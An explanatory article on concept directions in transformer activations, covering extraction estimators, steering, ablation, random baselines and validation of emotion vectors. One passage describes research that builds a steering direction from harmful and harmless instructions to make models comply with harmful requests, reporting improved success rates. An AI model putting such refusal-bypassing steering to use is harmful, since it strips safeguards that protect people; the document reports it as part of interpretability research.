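# Interpreting concept directions in transformers and testing them against random-direction baselines

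## What a concept direction is and what it is claimed to show

A concept direction is a vector in a transformer's activation space that researchers link to a concept such as fear, sentiment or truthfulness. They compute it from the model's activations, the numbers it produces internally while processing text. Some use the direction to estimate how strongly a passage involves the concept, while others add it to the activations as the model runs to push the output towards the concept.

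One recent set of concept directions comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each of 171 emotion words, such as "afraid", from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on short stories about characters who feel the emotion. They stress that the vectors do not show whether the model feels anything. The narrower question of whether such a vector represents the concept at all is open, as is the question of what to measure to find out.

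### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer starts with a vector of d numbers for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. The size d is 768 in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. A stack of layers updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block (or MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately.

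The attention and MLP blocks each compute a new vector of the same length and add it to the existing one, so the vector after a layer equals the vector before it plus the attention output plus the MLP output (*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Directions are worth looking for in large part because whatever one layer adds along a direction stays there for all later layers, unless one of them adds something that cancels it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

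### One attention head

An attention block consists of several heads that run side by side. A head works in a smaller space of d_k dimensions, its head space (64 in GPT-2 small, 128 in Llama 2 7B). For the token at position i, with residual vector x_i, it does the following:

1. It computes a query, q_i = W_Q x_i. For this token and every earlier one it also computes a key, k_j = W_K x_j, and a value, v_j = W_V x_j.
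2. It scores each position j by how well the query and the key match: q_i·k_j / √d_k, where the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights a_ij that sum to 1. Two positions with scores 2 and 0 get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12.
4. It averages the values with these weights and maps the result back to the full space: output_i = W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j. The block adds this output to the residual stream.

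W_Q, W_K and W_V each have d_k rows and d columns, and W_O has d rows and d_k columns. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes vectors as rows, so its formulas have x W_Q in place of W_Q x and transposed shapes, but the computation is the same. According to the primer, current models normalize the residual vector before each block, so a head receives a rescaled copy of x.

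### The linear representation hypothesis

The case for concept directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its common form holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the hypothesis is that a hidden state is the sum of one vector per concept present. If a text involves fear with strength 2 and rain with strength 1, the activation would be twice the fear vector plus the rain vector, plus the contributions of any other concepts present.

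*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features networks use are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has counterexamples. For instance, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because it doesn't specify which features are directions.

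How the concept is defined matters too. The survey describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small GPT model trained on records of games of Othello, a board game. They fitted linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to read off the state of the board. Probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. Someone who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

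Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the texts used for evaluation. For "afraid", the claim would be something like "a linear function of the activation about two-thirds of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicts whether a text involves fear, with at most a stated error on a stated set of texts". This is narrower than "the model has a fear direction", but it can be shown to be false.

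### More concepts than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the model gives concepts directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This works because any one text involves few of the concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if at most k of m features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough both to store them linearly and to read them back linearly within a fixed error. Because m is inside the logarithm, doubling the dimensions while k stays the same roughly squares the number of features that fit. The proof establishes only what is possible, and nobody has shown that trained models come close to the limit.

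When concept directions are not orthogonal, measuring one concept also picks up others, which is called interference. Suppose that "afraid" lies along (1, 0) and "sad" along (0.6, 0.8) in a toy space of two dimensions. A text that is sad with strength 1 and not frightening still scores 0.6 when measured along the "afraid" direction. Measuring along (1, −0.75) instead gives 0 for sadness and 1 for fear. So the vector that best measures a concept can differ from the vector that the model adds to express it. Garg and colleagues call the first a probe vector and the second a representation vector. Researchers commonly use one vector both to measure a concept and to steer the model, which assumes that the same vector works for both.

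Superposition also makes extraction harder. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction recovered from a finite set of contrasting texts can pick up other factors that co-occur with the concept. For example, if the frightening stories used to extract a fear vector mostly take place at night, the vector will also partly represent night.

### Reading, steering and ablating

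Let u be a concept direction with length 1 and x an activation. Researchers do three basic things with the pair.

- **Reading** means projecting the activation onto the direction, which gives a single number, x·u. If the direction represents the concept, this number should rise as the concept becomes more present.
- **Steering** means adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs: x becomes x + c u. The coefficient c sets the dose, and a negative c pushes away from the concept.
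- **Ablation** means removing whatever the activation has along the direction: x becomes x − (x·u) u. The projection is then exactly zero and everything perpendicular to u stays as it was.

If x = (3, 1, 2) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the reading is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Steering with c = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6, 2), which has a reading of 4.6. Ablation gives (1.44, −1.08, 2), which has a reading of 0.

The doses used in experiments can be large. Sofroniew and colleagues express theirs as a fraction of the average length of the residual vector at that layer. In their preference experiment they used 0.5, so the vector they added was half as long as a typical activation.

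### Three claims that often run together

The claim "We found the model's fear direction" can mean that fear can be read from the direction, that the model uses the direction, or that the effects are specific to it, and each of these needs its own evidence.

A concept is **readable** from a direction if projections onto that direction track the concept in texts that weren't used to build it, preferably texts that never name the concept. There is some evidence of this for the "afraid" vector. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from a user whose apartment is being broken into while their phone runs out of battery, and the vector activated although the message contains no word for fear. They also varied only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that the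 "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell as the dose became life-threatening. Because almost all the words stayed the same, vocabulary cannot explain much of that change.

A concept can be readable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. To show that a model uses a concept, researchers have to change the activation and see how the output changes. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector on the tokens of some activities raised those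 activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

Steering shows that the output responds when somebody pushes the activation along u, possibly to values that never occur in ordinary text, but not whether the model relies on u when nobody intervenes. Ablation tests that reliance more directly but can fail to detect it, because a network may carry the same information along several routes, and then removing one changes nothing. Millière and Buckner describe a method for the linear part of this problem, iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, removes its direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until linear probes find little more.

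Even a real change in behaviour may not be specific to fear. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) lists other things that could produce it: a direction that disrupts the model broadly, an artifact of how the vector was built, or a general tendency to oppose the user. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards and away from an event category labelled SOCIAL, and also tested one random direction. Compared with no steering, the random direction lowered the SOCIAL rate by 6.58 percentage points at strength 16 and by 7.81 at strength 32. Judged only against the unsteered model, it would have looked like a weak direction against SOCIAL. The intended direction still differed clearly from the random one, by +23.70 or −17.78 points at strength 16, depending on which way the model was steered.

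There is partial evidence of this kind for the emotion vectors. Across 35 vectors applied at the same strength, the shift in preference correlated with how well each vector's reading had predicted preference beforehand (r = 0.85). A general disturbance would not make "blissful" and "hostile" shift preference in opposite directions. But the vectors vary most along an axis from pleasant to unpleasant, so a drop in preference under "afraid" could come from unpleasantness in general. To show that it comes from fear, an experiment would need to measure an outcome that "afraid" should affect differently from "sad" and "angry".

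### Null hypotheses, baselines and p-values

A null hypothesis is the uninteresting explanation that a result has to rule out. A baseline measures what happens when that explanation is true. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a small p-value is evidence only against the particular null hypothesis that the baselines represent.

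| Claim about "afraid" | Null hypothesis | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The method would do as well without any learned link to fear | The same method on shuffled labels, or on an untrained network |
| Used | The output does not depend on this direction | The same prompts without the intervention |
| Specific | Other directions at the same dose do as much | Steering or ablation with many other directions |

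With B baselines, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) computes the p-value as p = (1 + the number of baselines that score at least as high as the tested direction) / (B + 1). If 3 of 100 random directions score at least as high, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both counts includes the tested direction among the draws and keeps p above zero.

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis. The paper reports a similar result for language models. Linear probes trained on the activations of BERT, an older Google model, detected sentiment in film reviews much better than random guessing at every layer. But when the procedure was repeated on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable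 from the copies. A random network probably still preserves information about which words a text contains, and that information helps a lot in detecting the sentiment of film reviews.

The number of dimensions makes the problem worse. Finding a direction w that gives each of n texts a chosen score y_i means solving n equations, w·x_i = y_i, in d unknowns, where x_i is the activation for text i and d is the number of dimensions. When n is no larger than d and no activation is a linear combination of the others, a solution exists for any choice of scores. With 200 such texts and d = 4,096, some direction therefore perfectly separates the texts labeled "afraid" from the rest, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

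Simple averaging has this problem too. Subtracting the mean activations of two randomly assigned groups of 100 texts gives a vector that separates those groups. If the activations were pure noise, spread equally over all dimensions, the groups would be about √(2d/n) standard deviations apart along this vector, where n is now the size of each group. For d = 4,096, that is about 9 standard deviations. Real activations concentrate in fewer effective dimensions, so the separation is smaller in practice, and it disappears on new texts.

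The angles between concept vectors can also be misleading, because even random concepts have nearly perpendicular vectors in high-dimensional spaces. Lee and colleagues credit this observation to Golechha and Nandi, who made it after Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that concepts which can vary independently have perpendicular vectors under a suitable measure, a result that seemed to show meaningful structure.

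## Extracting a direction from activations

To compute a concept direction, researchers collect texts that differ in the concept, run the model on them, record activations at chosen tokens and a chosen layer, and reduce the recordings to one vector. Many then remove unwanted components from that vector. Any of these choices can change the result a lot. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed vectors for the same behaviours from the same questions, varying only the prompt format. The cosine similarity between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

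### Choosing the contrasting texts

The vector also captures whatever co-occurs with the concept, so the two groups of texts should differ in the concept and as little else as possible.

A direction can be extracted from pairs of nearly identical texts. Braun used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the behaviour of AI assistants. In a set about short-sightedness, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Braun ran Llama 2 7B Chat on each question twice, once with the letter of the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the letter of the patient one. The two texts differ only in that letter, so topic, length and style can't explain a difference in the activations, but the letter itself can. If the short-sighted answer were always B, the average difference in activations would partly represent "B rather than A". The letters cancel out only if the short-sighted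 answer is A about as often as it is B.

Longer passages are closer to the way a concept appears in ordinary text, but they differ from one another in many ways besides the concept. A common mistake is to leave the concept word in the passages. If the frightening texts contain "afraid" and the others don't, the vector may only detect the word. Sofroniew and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories that never used the emotion word or a direct synonym and instead conveyed the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. This helps only if researchers later run the model on the story without the writing instructions, because the instructions contain the word and attention can copy information about it to every token of the story.

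Topic is another common confound, so each topic should appear equally often with every emotion. The source of the texts can also be a confound. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 harmful instructions from safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, to find a direction that makes models comply with harmful requests. The two sources probably differ in phrasing and length as well as in harmfulness, and the difference between their mean activations would reflect all three.

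### Choosing the tokens and the layer

Researchers usually record either the activation at the last token of a text or the average activation over many tokens. Averaging reduces the effect of individual words, while the last token's activation is what the model uses to predict the next token.

In Braun's comparison, similarity was lowest between formats that recorded activations at different positions. Some formats filled in the answer letter and recorded there. Others left out the answer, put an instruction or examples encouraging or discouraging the behaviour before the question, and recorded at the end of the prompt. Braun's explanation is that the model chooses an answer at the end of the prompt, whereas at the answer letter it predicts what comes next.

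Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which each of two speakers had a separately assigned emotion, then computed vectors for the emotion of the person speaking and for the emotion of the other person. For the same emotion word, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. Two "fear" vectors computed from different sets of tokens can therefore point in almost unrelated directions, and both can be reasonable.

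Most researchers extract the direction from a layer in the middle of the model or somewhat later, because early layers mostly reflect the local meaning of words and later layers combine it with context. Braun used layer 13 of 32, following earlier work. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through. According to Pham and colleagues, researchers often compute a candidate vector at every layer and token position, then keep the one with the strongest or most interpretable steering effect, or one chosen using a statistic such as its similarity to the other candidates.

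Choosing the layer and position on the test data inflates the measured accuracy. Suppose the directions at all 32 layers are useless, so each has an expected accuracy of 50% on 100 test texts. The standard error of each accuracy is 5 percentage points, and if the layers were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 60%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. Splitting the texts three ways avoids the problem, with one part used to compute the directions, another to choose the layer and position, and the last only for the final test.

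### Five estimators

Let x_i⁺ be the activation for text i with the concept and x_i⁻ the activation for its counterpart without the concept. Let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the means of x_i⁺ and x_i⁻, and δ_i = x_i⁺ − x_i⁻ the difference within pair i. With more than two classes, μ_c is the mean for class c and C is the number of classes. For logistic regression, y_i is +1 for texts with the concept and −1 for texts without it.

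| Estimator | Formula | Recovers the concept if |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | v = μ⁺ − μ⁻ | The concept shifts the mean and everything else is balanced between the groups |
| One class against the mean | v_c = μ_c − (μ_1 + … + μ_C)/C | The same holds, and the average over the classes is a sensible zero point |
| Mean paired difference | v = (1/n) Σ δ_i | Other differences within pairs cancel out over many pairs |
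| Top principal component of paired differences | The unit vector w that maximizes Σ (w·δ_i)² | The concept is the largest source of difference within pairs |
| Logistic regression | The w and b that minimize Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·x_i + b))) + λ w·w | The concept changes the log-odds linearly, and there are enough texts for the number of dimensions |

The top three rows are closely related. The mean paired difference equals the difference in means over the same texts because it adds and subtracts the same numbers in another order, so pairing the texts differently doesn't change the vector. Pairing does encourage researchers to match the texts closely, and it lets them see how much the individual differences agree.

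Subtracting the mean of all classes gives nearly the same vector as subtracting the mean of the other classes. If the classes are the same size, μ_c minus the mean of the others is C/(C − 1) times v_c, so the two vectors have the same direction and, for 171 emotions, differ in length by 0.6%. The choice of classes matters more. A fear vector computed relative to the average of 171 emotions measures what distinguishes fear from emotion in general, while one computed relative to neutral text also measures emotionality.

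In logistic regression, w·x + b estimates the log-odds that a text involves the concept. The term λ w·w penalizes large weights. Without this penalty, the fit is not unique when there are fewer texts than dimensions.

### Where the estimators disagree

Suppose the concept moves the activation by 1 along the first axis in every pair. An unrelated feature, such as whether the narrator speaks in the first or third person, moves it by 3 along the second axis, up or down at random. The paired differences are then (1, 3) and (1, −3) in roughly equal numbers. Their mean approaches (1, 0), the concept direction. Their top principal component is (0, 1), the direction of the unrelated feature, because 3² is larger than 1².

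Adding pairs brings the mean closer to the concept direction, while the principal component converges on the nuisance direction. With 20 pairs, the mean is typically off by 3/√20, or about 0.67, along the second axis, which puts it about 34 degrees from the concept direction. With 250 pairs, the angle falls to about 11 degrees.

Standard software for principal component analysis subtracts the mean of the data before finding components. Here the data are the paired differences, and their mean is the direction researchers want, so centring removes it. A principal component also has no sign, so researchers need the labels to know which end means "afraid". If the concept dominates the differences, the uncentred first component and the mean lie along nearly the same line, and computing both and comparing them takes very little compute.

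Logistic regression can also disagree with difference in means because it accounts for how activations vary within each class. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, its weights approach a multiple of Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻) as the amount of data grows. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the same formula. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives noisy directions less weight and uses correlated ones to cancel noise. Pham and colleagues note that the difference in means gives the LDA direction when activations spread equally in all directions within each class.

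Difference in means and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) can give different directions. Suppose a concept shifts the first coordinate by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, and both coordinates have variance 1 within each class, with correlation 0.9. Difference in means gives (1, 0), along which the classes are 1 standard deviation apart. LDA gives (1, −0.9), along which they are 2.3 standard deviations apart, because subtracting the second coordinate cancels most of the noise in the first. The LDA direction is much better for reading the concept but questionable for steering, since almost half of the squared length of the added vector is along a coordinate that the concept doesn't affect.

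Braun's data seem to contain cases like this. In the datasets where steering worked worst, the activations for matching and non-matching answers overlapped along the difference in means, but they were fully separate along the LDA direction and overlapped only minimally along the logistic-regression direction. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions and measured the separation on the same activations. With fewer activations than dimensions, even random labels are usually separable. Showing that the extra separation is real would require a test on new questions.

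A concept may also change only the spread of the activations. If frightening texts scatter widely in both directions along some axis and calm texts stay near its middle, the two groups have the same mean there, so the difference in means is zero. Logistic regression misses the concept too, because a weighted sum can't treat both high and low values as evidence of fear. The top principal component of paired differences may find the axis, since the differences along it are large, but a high reading is then no better a sign of fear than a low one. Pham and colleagues prove that differences in variance can carry usable information in a simplified model of superposition. Their method, based on this result, multiplies activations by a large random matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and takes the difference in means in the larger space. In their attempts to make models comply with harmful requests,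 this raised the success rate by about 6% for Google's Gemma 2 9B and less for the other models. So the ordinary difference in means was missing something on that task, though apparently not much.

### When the pairs disagree with their mean

An average of paired differences always exists, even if the pairs have nothing in common. Directional agreement measures how well the average describes the individual pairs. It is the mean cosine similarity between each difference and the vector:

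agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(δ_i, v)

Among Braun's 36 datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering pushed the model away from the intended answer. The share of such questions ranged from 3% to 50%.

Braun also divided the average length of the paired differences by the length of their mean. This ratio is 1 if all differences are identical, and it grows as they cancel each other out. It was around 2 for the datasets that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. The lengths of individual differences varied by similar proportions in all datasets, so inconsistent directions, rather than inconsistent lengths, seem to make steering harder.

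Because v is the mean of the differences, their projections onto v average to the length of v. If the differences have similar lengths, their average cosine with v is therefore about 1 divided by the ratio of their typical length to the length of v. In the good case, a ratio of 2, the average cosine is about 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. At a ratio of 4, the average cosine is about 0.25, and only about one-sixteenth of a typical difference's squared length lies along v.

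The rest is whatever else varies within pairs. In Braun's texts, the answer letter is a likely source, because the activation at the letter A must differ from the activation at the letter B whatever the question. If the letters are balanced, their effect cancels out of the mean but remains in each difference, so the top principal component of the differences could well be the letter. The concept itself may also be mixed. One of the "afraid" stories in Anthropic's dataset is about an employee dreading a meeting, and another is about someone who suspects a murder. If the model represents social and physical fear differently, their average may describe both poorly.

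Collecting more pairs makes the vector more stable but doesn't make the pairs agree with each other, so an almost perfectly stable vector can still describe nearly every pair poorly. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff et al., 2025), a shorter paper about the same experiments as the thesis, reports that vectors computed from 5 to 30 pairs vary widely from sample to sample, while vectors from 200 to 500 pairs have cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other. According to the thesis, about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector on most datasets, meaning that its cosine with a vector from 500 pairs exceeds 0.95. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, which raises that cosine somewhat.

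The average cosine between the differences and their mean needs a baseline because each difference is included in that mean. Even n unrelated differences of similar length have an average cosine of about 1/√n with their mean. This is a negligible 0.06 for 250 pairs, but 0.32 for 10 pairs, which is higher than the value for Braun's least steerable datasets. Comparing each difference with the mean of the others removes this bias.

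High agreement doesn't guarantee a good direction either. When Braun put instructions or worked examples before the questions, agreement rose. In the formats without a filled-in answer, a vector from just 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets. Yet no format steered the model consistently better than the others. One likely reason is that the positive prompts all contain similar instructions, so the differences align partly because of the instructions and not only because of the behaviour. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing concepts within one format but misleading for comparing formats. The measurements also cover only multiple-choice questions on one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, so the thresholds may not carry over to story-based vectors.

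### The recipe behind the emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues did not use pairs. Their procedure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has five steps.

1. For each of 171 emotion words and each of 100 topics, the model wrote 12 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels the emotion. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. The topics are everyday situations such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The researchers read ten randomly chosen stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the emotion was there.
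2. They ran the model on the stories and averaged the residual stream over all tokens of a story from the 50th onwards.
3. They averaged these story vectors over the 1,200 stories for each emotion, which gives μ_c.
4. They subtracted the mean over all emotions.
5. They removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

Using the same topics for all emotions removes the average effect of topic. If stories about fences add some component to the activations, they add it equally to all 171 means, and step 4 subtracts it. Interactions between topic and emotion remain. A frightening story about a letter hidden in a used book turns into a story about a murder, and a happy one presumably doesn't, so the "afraid" vector may partly represent crime.

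Starting at the 50th token skips the openings of the stories, where the emotion may not be apparent yet. Averaging over the remaining tokens removes much of what is specific to individual words, but including tokens that don't express the emotion weakens the signal. Because all the stories in a class share the emotion while their other content varies, averaging over 1,200 stories should preserve the emotion signal and remove most of the rest.

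Subtracting the mean over emotions removes what all the stories have in common: English prose, a narrative style, the habits of the model that wrote them, and emotionality in general. The mean becomes the zero point, and it depends on which emotions are on the list. The list includes "afraid", "frightened", "scared", "terrified" and "panicked", so the mean contains a good deal of fear. A list with fewer synonyms for fear would have made all 171 vectors slightly different.

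The last step is the clean-up. The researchers had found that things unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the readings. So they had a model write neutral dialogues, in which a person asks an AI about code, facts or work tasks and neither shows any feeling, not even a pleasantry. They computed the principal components of the activations on these dialogues and took as many of the top ones, p_1 to p_K, as it took to explain 50% of the variance. Then they removed the emotion vector's component along each of them:

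v′ = v − Σ_k (v·p_k) p_k

Afterwards, a text's position along p_k no longer affects its reading, since v′·p_k = 0. If p_1 separates code from prose, for example, v′ gives the same reading whether the activation is more code-like or less. The step also removes any real information about emotion along those components. The cosine between v and v′ shows how much the direction changes. If the step removes 20% of the squared length of v, the cosine is √0.8, or about 0.89.

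Sofroniew and colleagues report that the clean-up smoothed some of the fluctuation in readings from token to token, but that their qualitative findings also hold with the raw vectors. This is reassuring about the projection, whose 50% setting is the most arbitrary in the procedure. The comparison doesn't test for confounds that are absent from the neutral dialogues, and the researchers think some confounds from the dataset probably remain.

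The published sample stories suggest that the direction may include a component for bodily symptoms. All five "afraid" stories and all five "nervous" stories describe symptoms such as a tight chest, shaking hands or shallow breathing, because the writing instructions ban the emotion word and ask for physical sensations in its place. Neutral dialogues about programming don't describe these symptoms, so the projection can't remove this component. Subtracting the mean over all emotions removes only the part that calm and cheerful stories share.

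A clean-up can also do harm if it subtracts the same shared component twice. Suppose all activations contain a large common part (10, 0), to which fear adds (0, 1) and joy adds (0, −1). The class means are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and subtracting their average gives opposite directions, (0, 1) and (0, −1). If somebody also subtracts the mean activation on neutral text, which is also about (10, 0), the results are (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Fear and joy now look almost identical, and steering with either mostly pushes the activation away from where ordinary text lies, which can garble the output. Projecting out a direction doesn't have this problem, because once the component is zero, removing it again changes nothing.

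### A probe for lasting emotional states

The emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current stretch of text. Sofroniew and colleagues used logistic regression to test whether the model also continuously represents how a speaker feels, at every token, including when the speaker is talking about something else.

They generated dialogues, each with a preamble describing a character's emotion. The character either expressed the emotion naturally, hid it, talked about a neutral topic, wrote a story, or discussed other people. They then trained one classifier to distinguish 15 emotions, using activations from the character's turns across all five conditions, and tested it on a held-out 10% of the data. Chance accuracy was 6.7%.

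| Condition | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Emotion expressed naturally | 71.3% |
| Emotion hidden | 76.0% |
| Not expressed, neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Not expressed, writing a story | 76.0% |
| Not expressed, discussing others | 82.6% |

The probe's results on natural documents weaken the evidence from these numbers that it found a lasting emotional state, even in characters who never show it. When the researchers ran it on a large collection of these documents, the readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings contained little recognizable emotion. In the same kind of check, the ordinary emotion vectors had responded most strongly to passages about the right emotion.

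Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the probe had overfitted to peculiarities of its training data. The held-out dialogues couldn't reveal this because they came from the same prompts and presumably had the same peculiarities. For example, a model writing a story as a secretly angry character may choose slightly different plots, and a classifier with thousands of weights can learn to use those differences. The preamble is another possible explanation, since attention can carry traces of its wording into later turns even if the model doesn't represent the speaker's state.

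The model may still have such a representation despite this failure. The researchers suggest that, if so, it is either nonlinear, in which case a linear probe could miss it, or implicit in the keys and values of earlier tokens, from which attention can retrieve a speaker's emotion when it becomes relevant.

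## Checking that the direction follows the concept

The method for computing emotion vectors produces a vector for any word on the list, whether or not the model represents the concept. To check that the "afraid" vector tracks fear, researchers measure the model's activations along it on texts that weren't used to compute it. Five tests are common, and each rules out a different uninteresting explanation for the measurements.

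| Test | Explanation it excludes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations on unseen documents | The vector responds only to peculiarities of the extraction stories | A vector for something that accompanies fear, such as a racing heart |
| Prompts that imply the concept without naming it | The vector detects the word "afraid" | A vector for unpleasantness or for dangerous topics |
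| Near-identical prompts that differ in one number | Vocabulary, topic, length or style drives the reading | A vector that rises with larger numbers |
| Negated statements | The vector detects emotion words whatever the sentence means | A vector for the tone of the upcoming reply |
| Projection onto the output vocabulary | The vector has no connection to words for the concept | A vector for the words alone |

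### Strongest activations on unseen documents

Sofroniew and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on several public collections of documents and chat logs, none of which contained their stories. They looked at the passages with the highest reading for each emotion vector and found that these illustrated the right emotions. The researchers showed examples but didn't count errors.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied Anthropic's published method to the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones to the same design. He then measured the activations of the 171 resulting vectors on 47,274 documents, about 25 million tokens, and recorded the token on which each vector peaked.

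For 52.6% of the vectors, the token with the highest reading was a numeral, punctuation, whitespace or a function word such as "the". The share that peaked on a token unrelated to the emotion may be higher, because Hollowell didn't judge whether the remaining peaks, all on content words, fitted the emotion. Many of the numerals came from chat logs in which the publisher had replaced people's names with placeholders such as "NAME_1". The surrounding sentence was about an emotion, but the highest reading fell on the digit. One patent for a combustion engine was among the top documents for both "desperate" and "surprised".

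As a baseline, Hollowell put 200 random directions through the same procedure, and 66% of their peaks fell on these kinds of tokens. The emotion vectors did better, but the gap is less certain than it looks because the emotion vectors' peaks aren't independent. For example, eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit in the same document.

The fear vectors overlapped almost as much. Hollowell took the 20 highest-scoring windows of text for each of 16 fear words, 320 in all, and they contained only 72 distinct peaks. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20. The shared peaks were often on words for physical symptoms, as one would expect if the extraction stories convey fear through tight chests and shaking hands. So this test is better evidence of a vector for the fear family, probably including its bodily symptoms, than of one that distinguishes being afraid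 from being terrified.

A list of top passages also leaves out medium readings, where most of the text is. A vector could peak on frightening scenes and still give moderately high readings to much unrelated text. Sampling passages from the whole range of readings, and having someone label them without seeing the readings, would show whether this happens.

### Prompts that imply the concept

The break-in message from the opening section is one of 12 that Sofroniew and colleagues wrote, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In other messages, a dog has died (sad), a coworker has taken the credit for a project (angry), and a son has graduated top of his class (proud). They read the vectors at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model replies, and the reading for the intended emotion was generally high.

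Some of the messages contain emotional language, such as "grateful" in the one for "loving" and "I feel terrible" at the end of the one for "guilty". All 12 messages also activated the "loving" vector, including the one about the break-in. Sofroniew and colleagues connect this to the assistant's tendency to reply with empathy. In a separate set of eight prompts, readings on the model's reply correlated more strongly with readings at the colon (r = 0.87) than with readings at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). A reading at the colon therefore reflects the reply the model is about to write as well as the situation in the prompt.

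Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, using the full recipe with 205,200 stories. For 9 of the 12 messages, the intended emotion had the highest reading of the 12 vectors. Random guessing would get one right on average. If the vectors could only separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions, picking at random within each group would get about one of the five clearly pleasant emotions and one of the six clearly unpleasant ones right, for a total of three if "surprised" was also correct. Nine correct is therefore good evidence that the vectors carry information about more than pleasantness.

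The result is somewhat weaker evidence about language models in general, because the full experiment reports only the model that did best overall in an earlier screening. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong's post about the same work, describes that screening, which compared several open models using 1,500 stories. Llama 3.1 8B did best, getting 6 of the 12 right.

Hollowell's version of the test failed. On base Gemma, the intended vector did not have the highest reading for any of the 12 messages. One reason may be that he took the readings at the end of the user's message. The other is that each vector had its own baseline. Suppose "calm" reads 5 on every text, while "afraid" reads 1 on ordinary text and 3 on frightening text. "Calm" then has the higher reading on the frightening text, although only "afraid" has responded to it. When Hollowell subtracted each vector's average over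 the 12 messages, the intended emotion was in the top 15 every time. He treats this as a clue rather than a result because he chose the correction after seeing the test fail. Anyone repeating the test should choose a zero point for each vector in advance, such as its average over neutral prompts.

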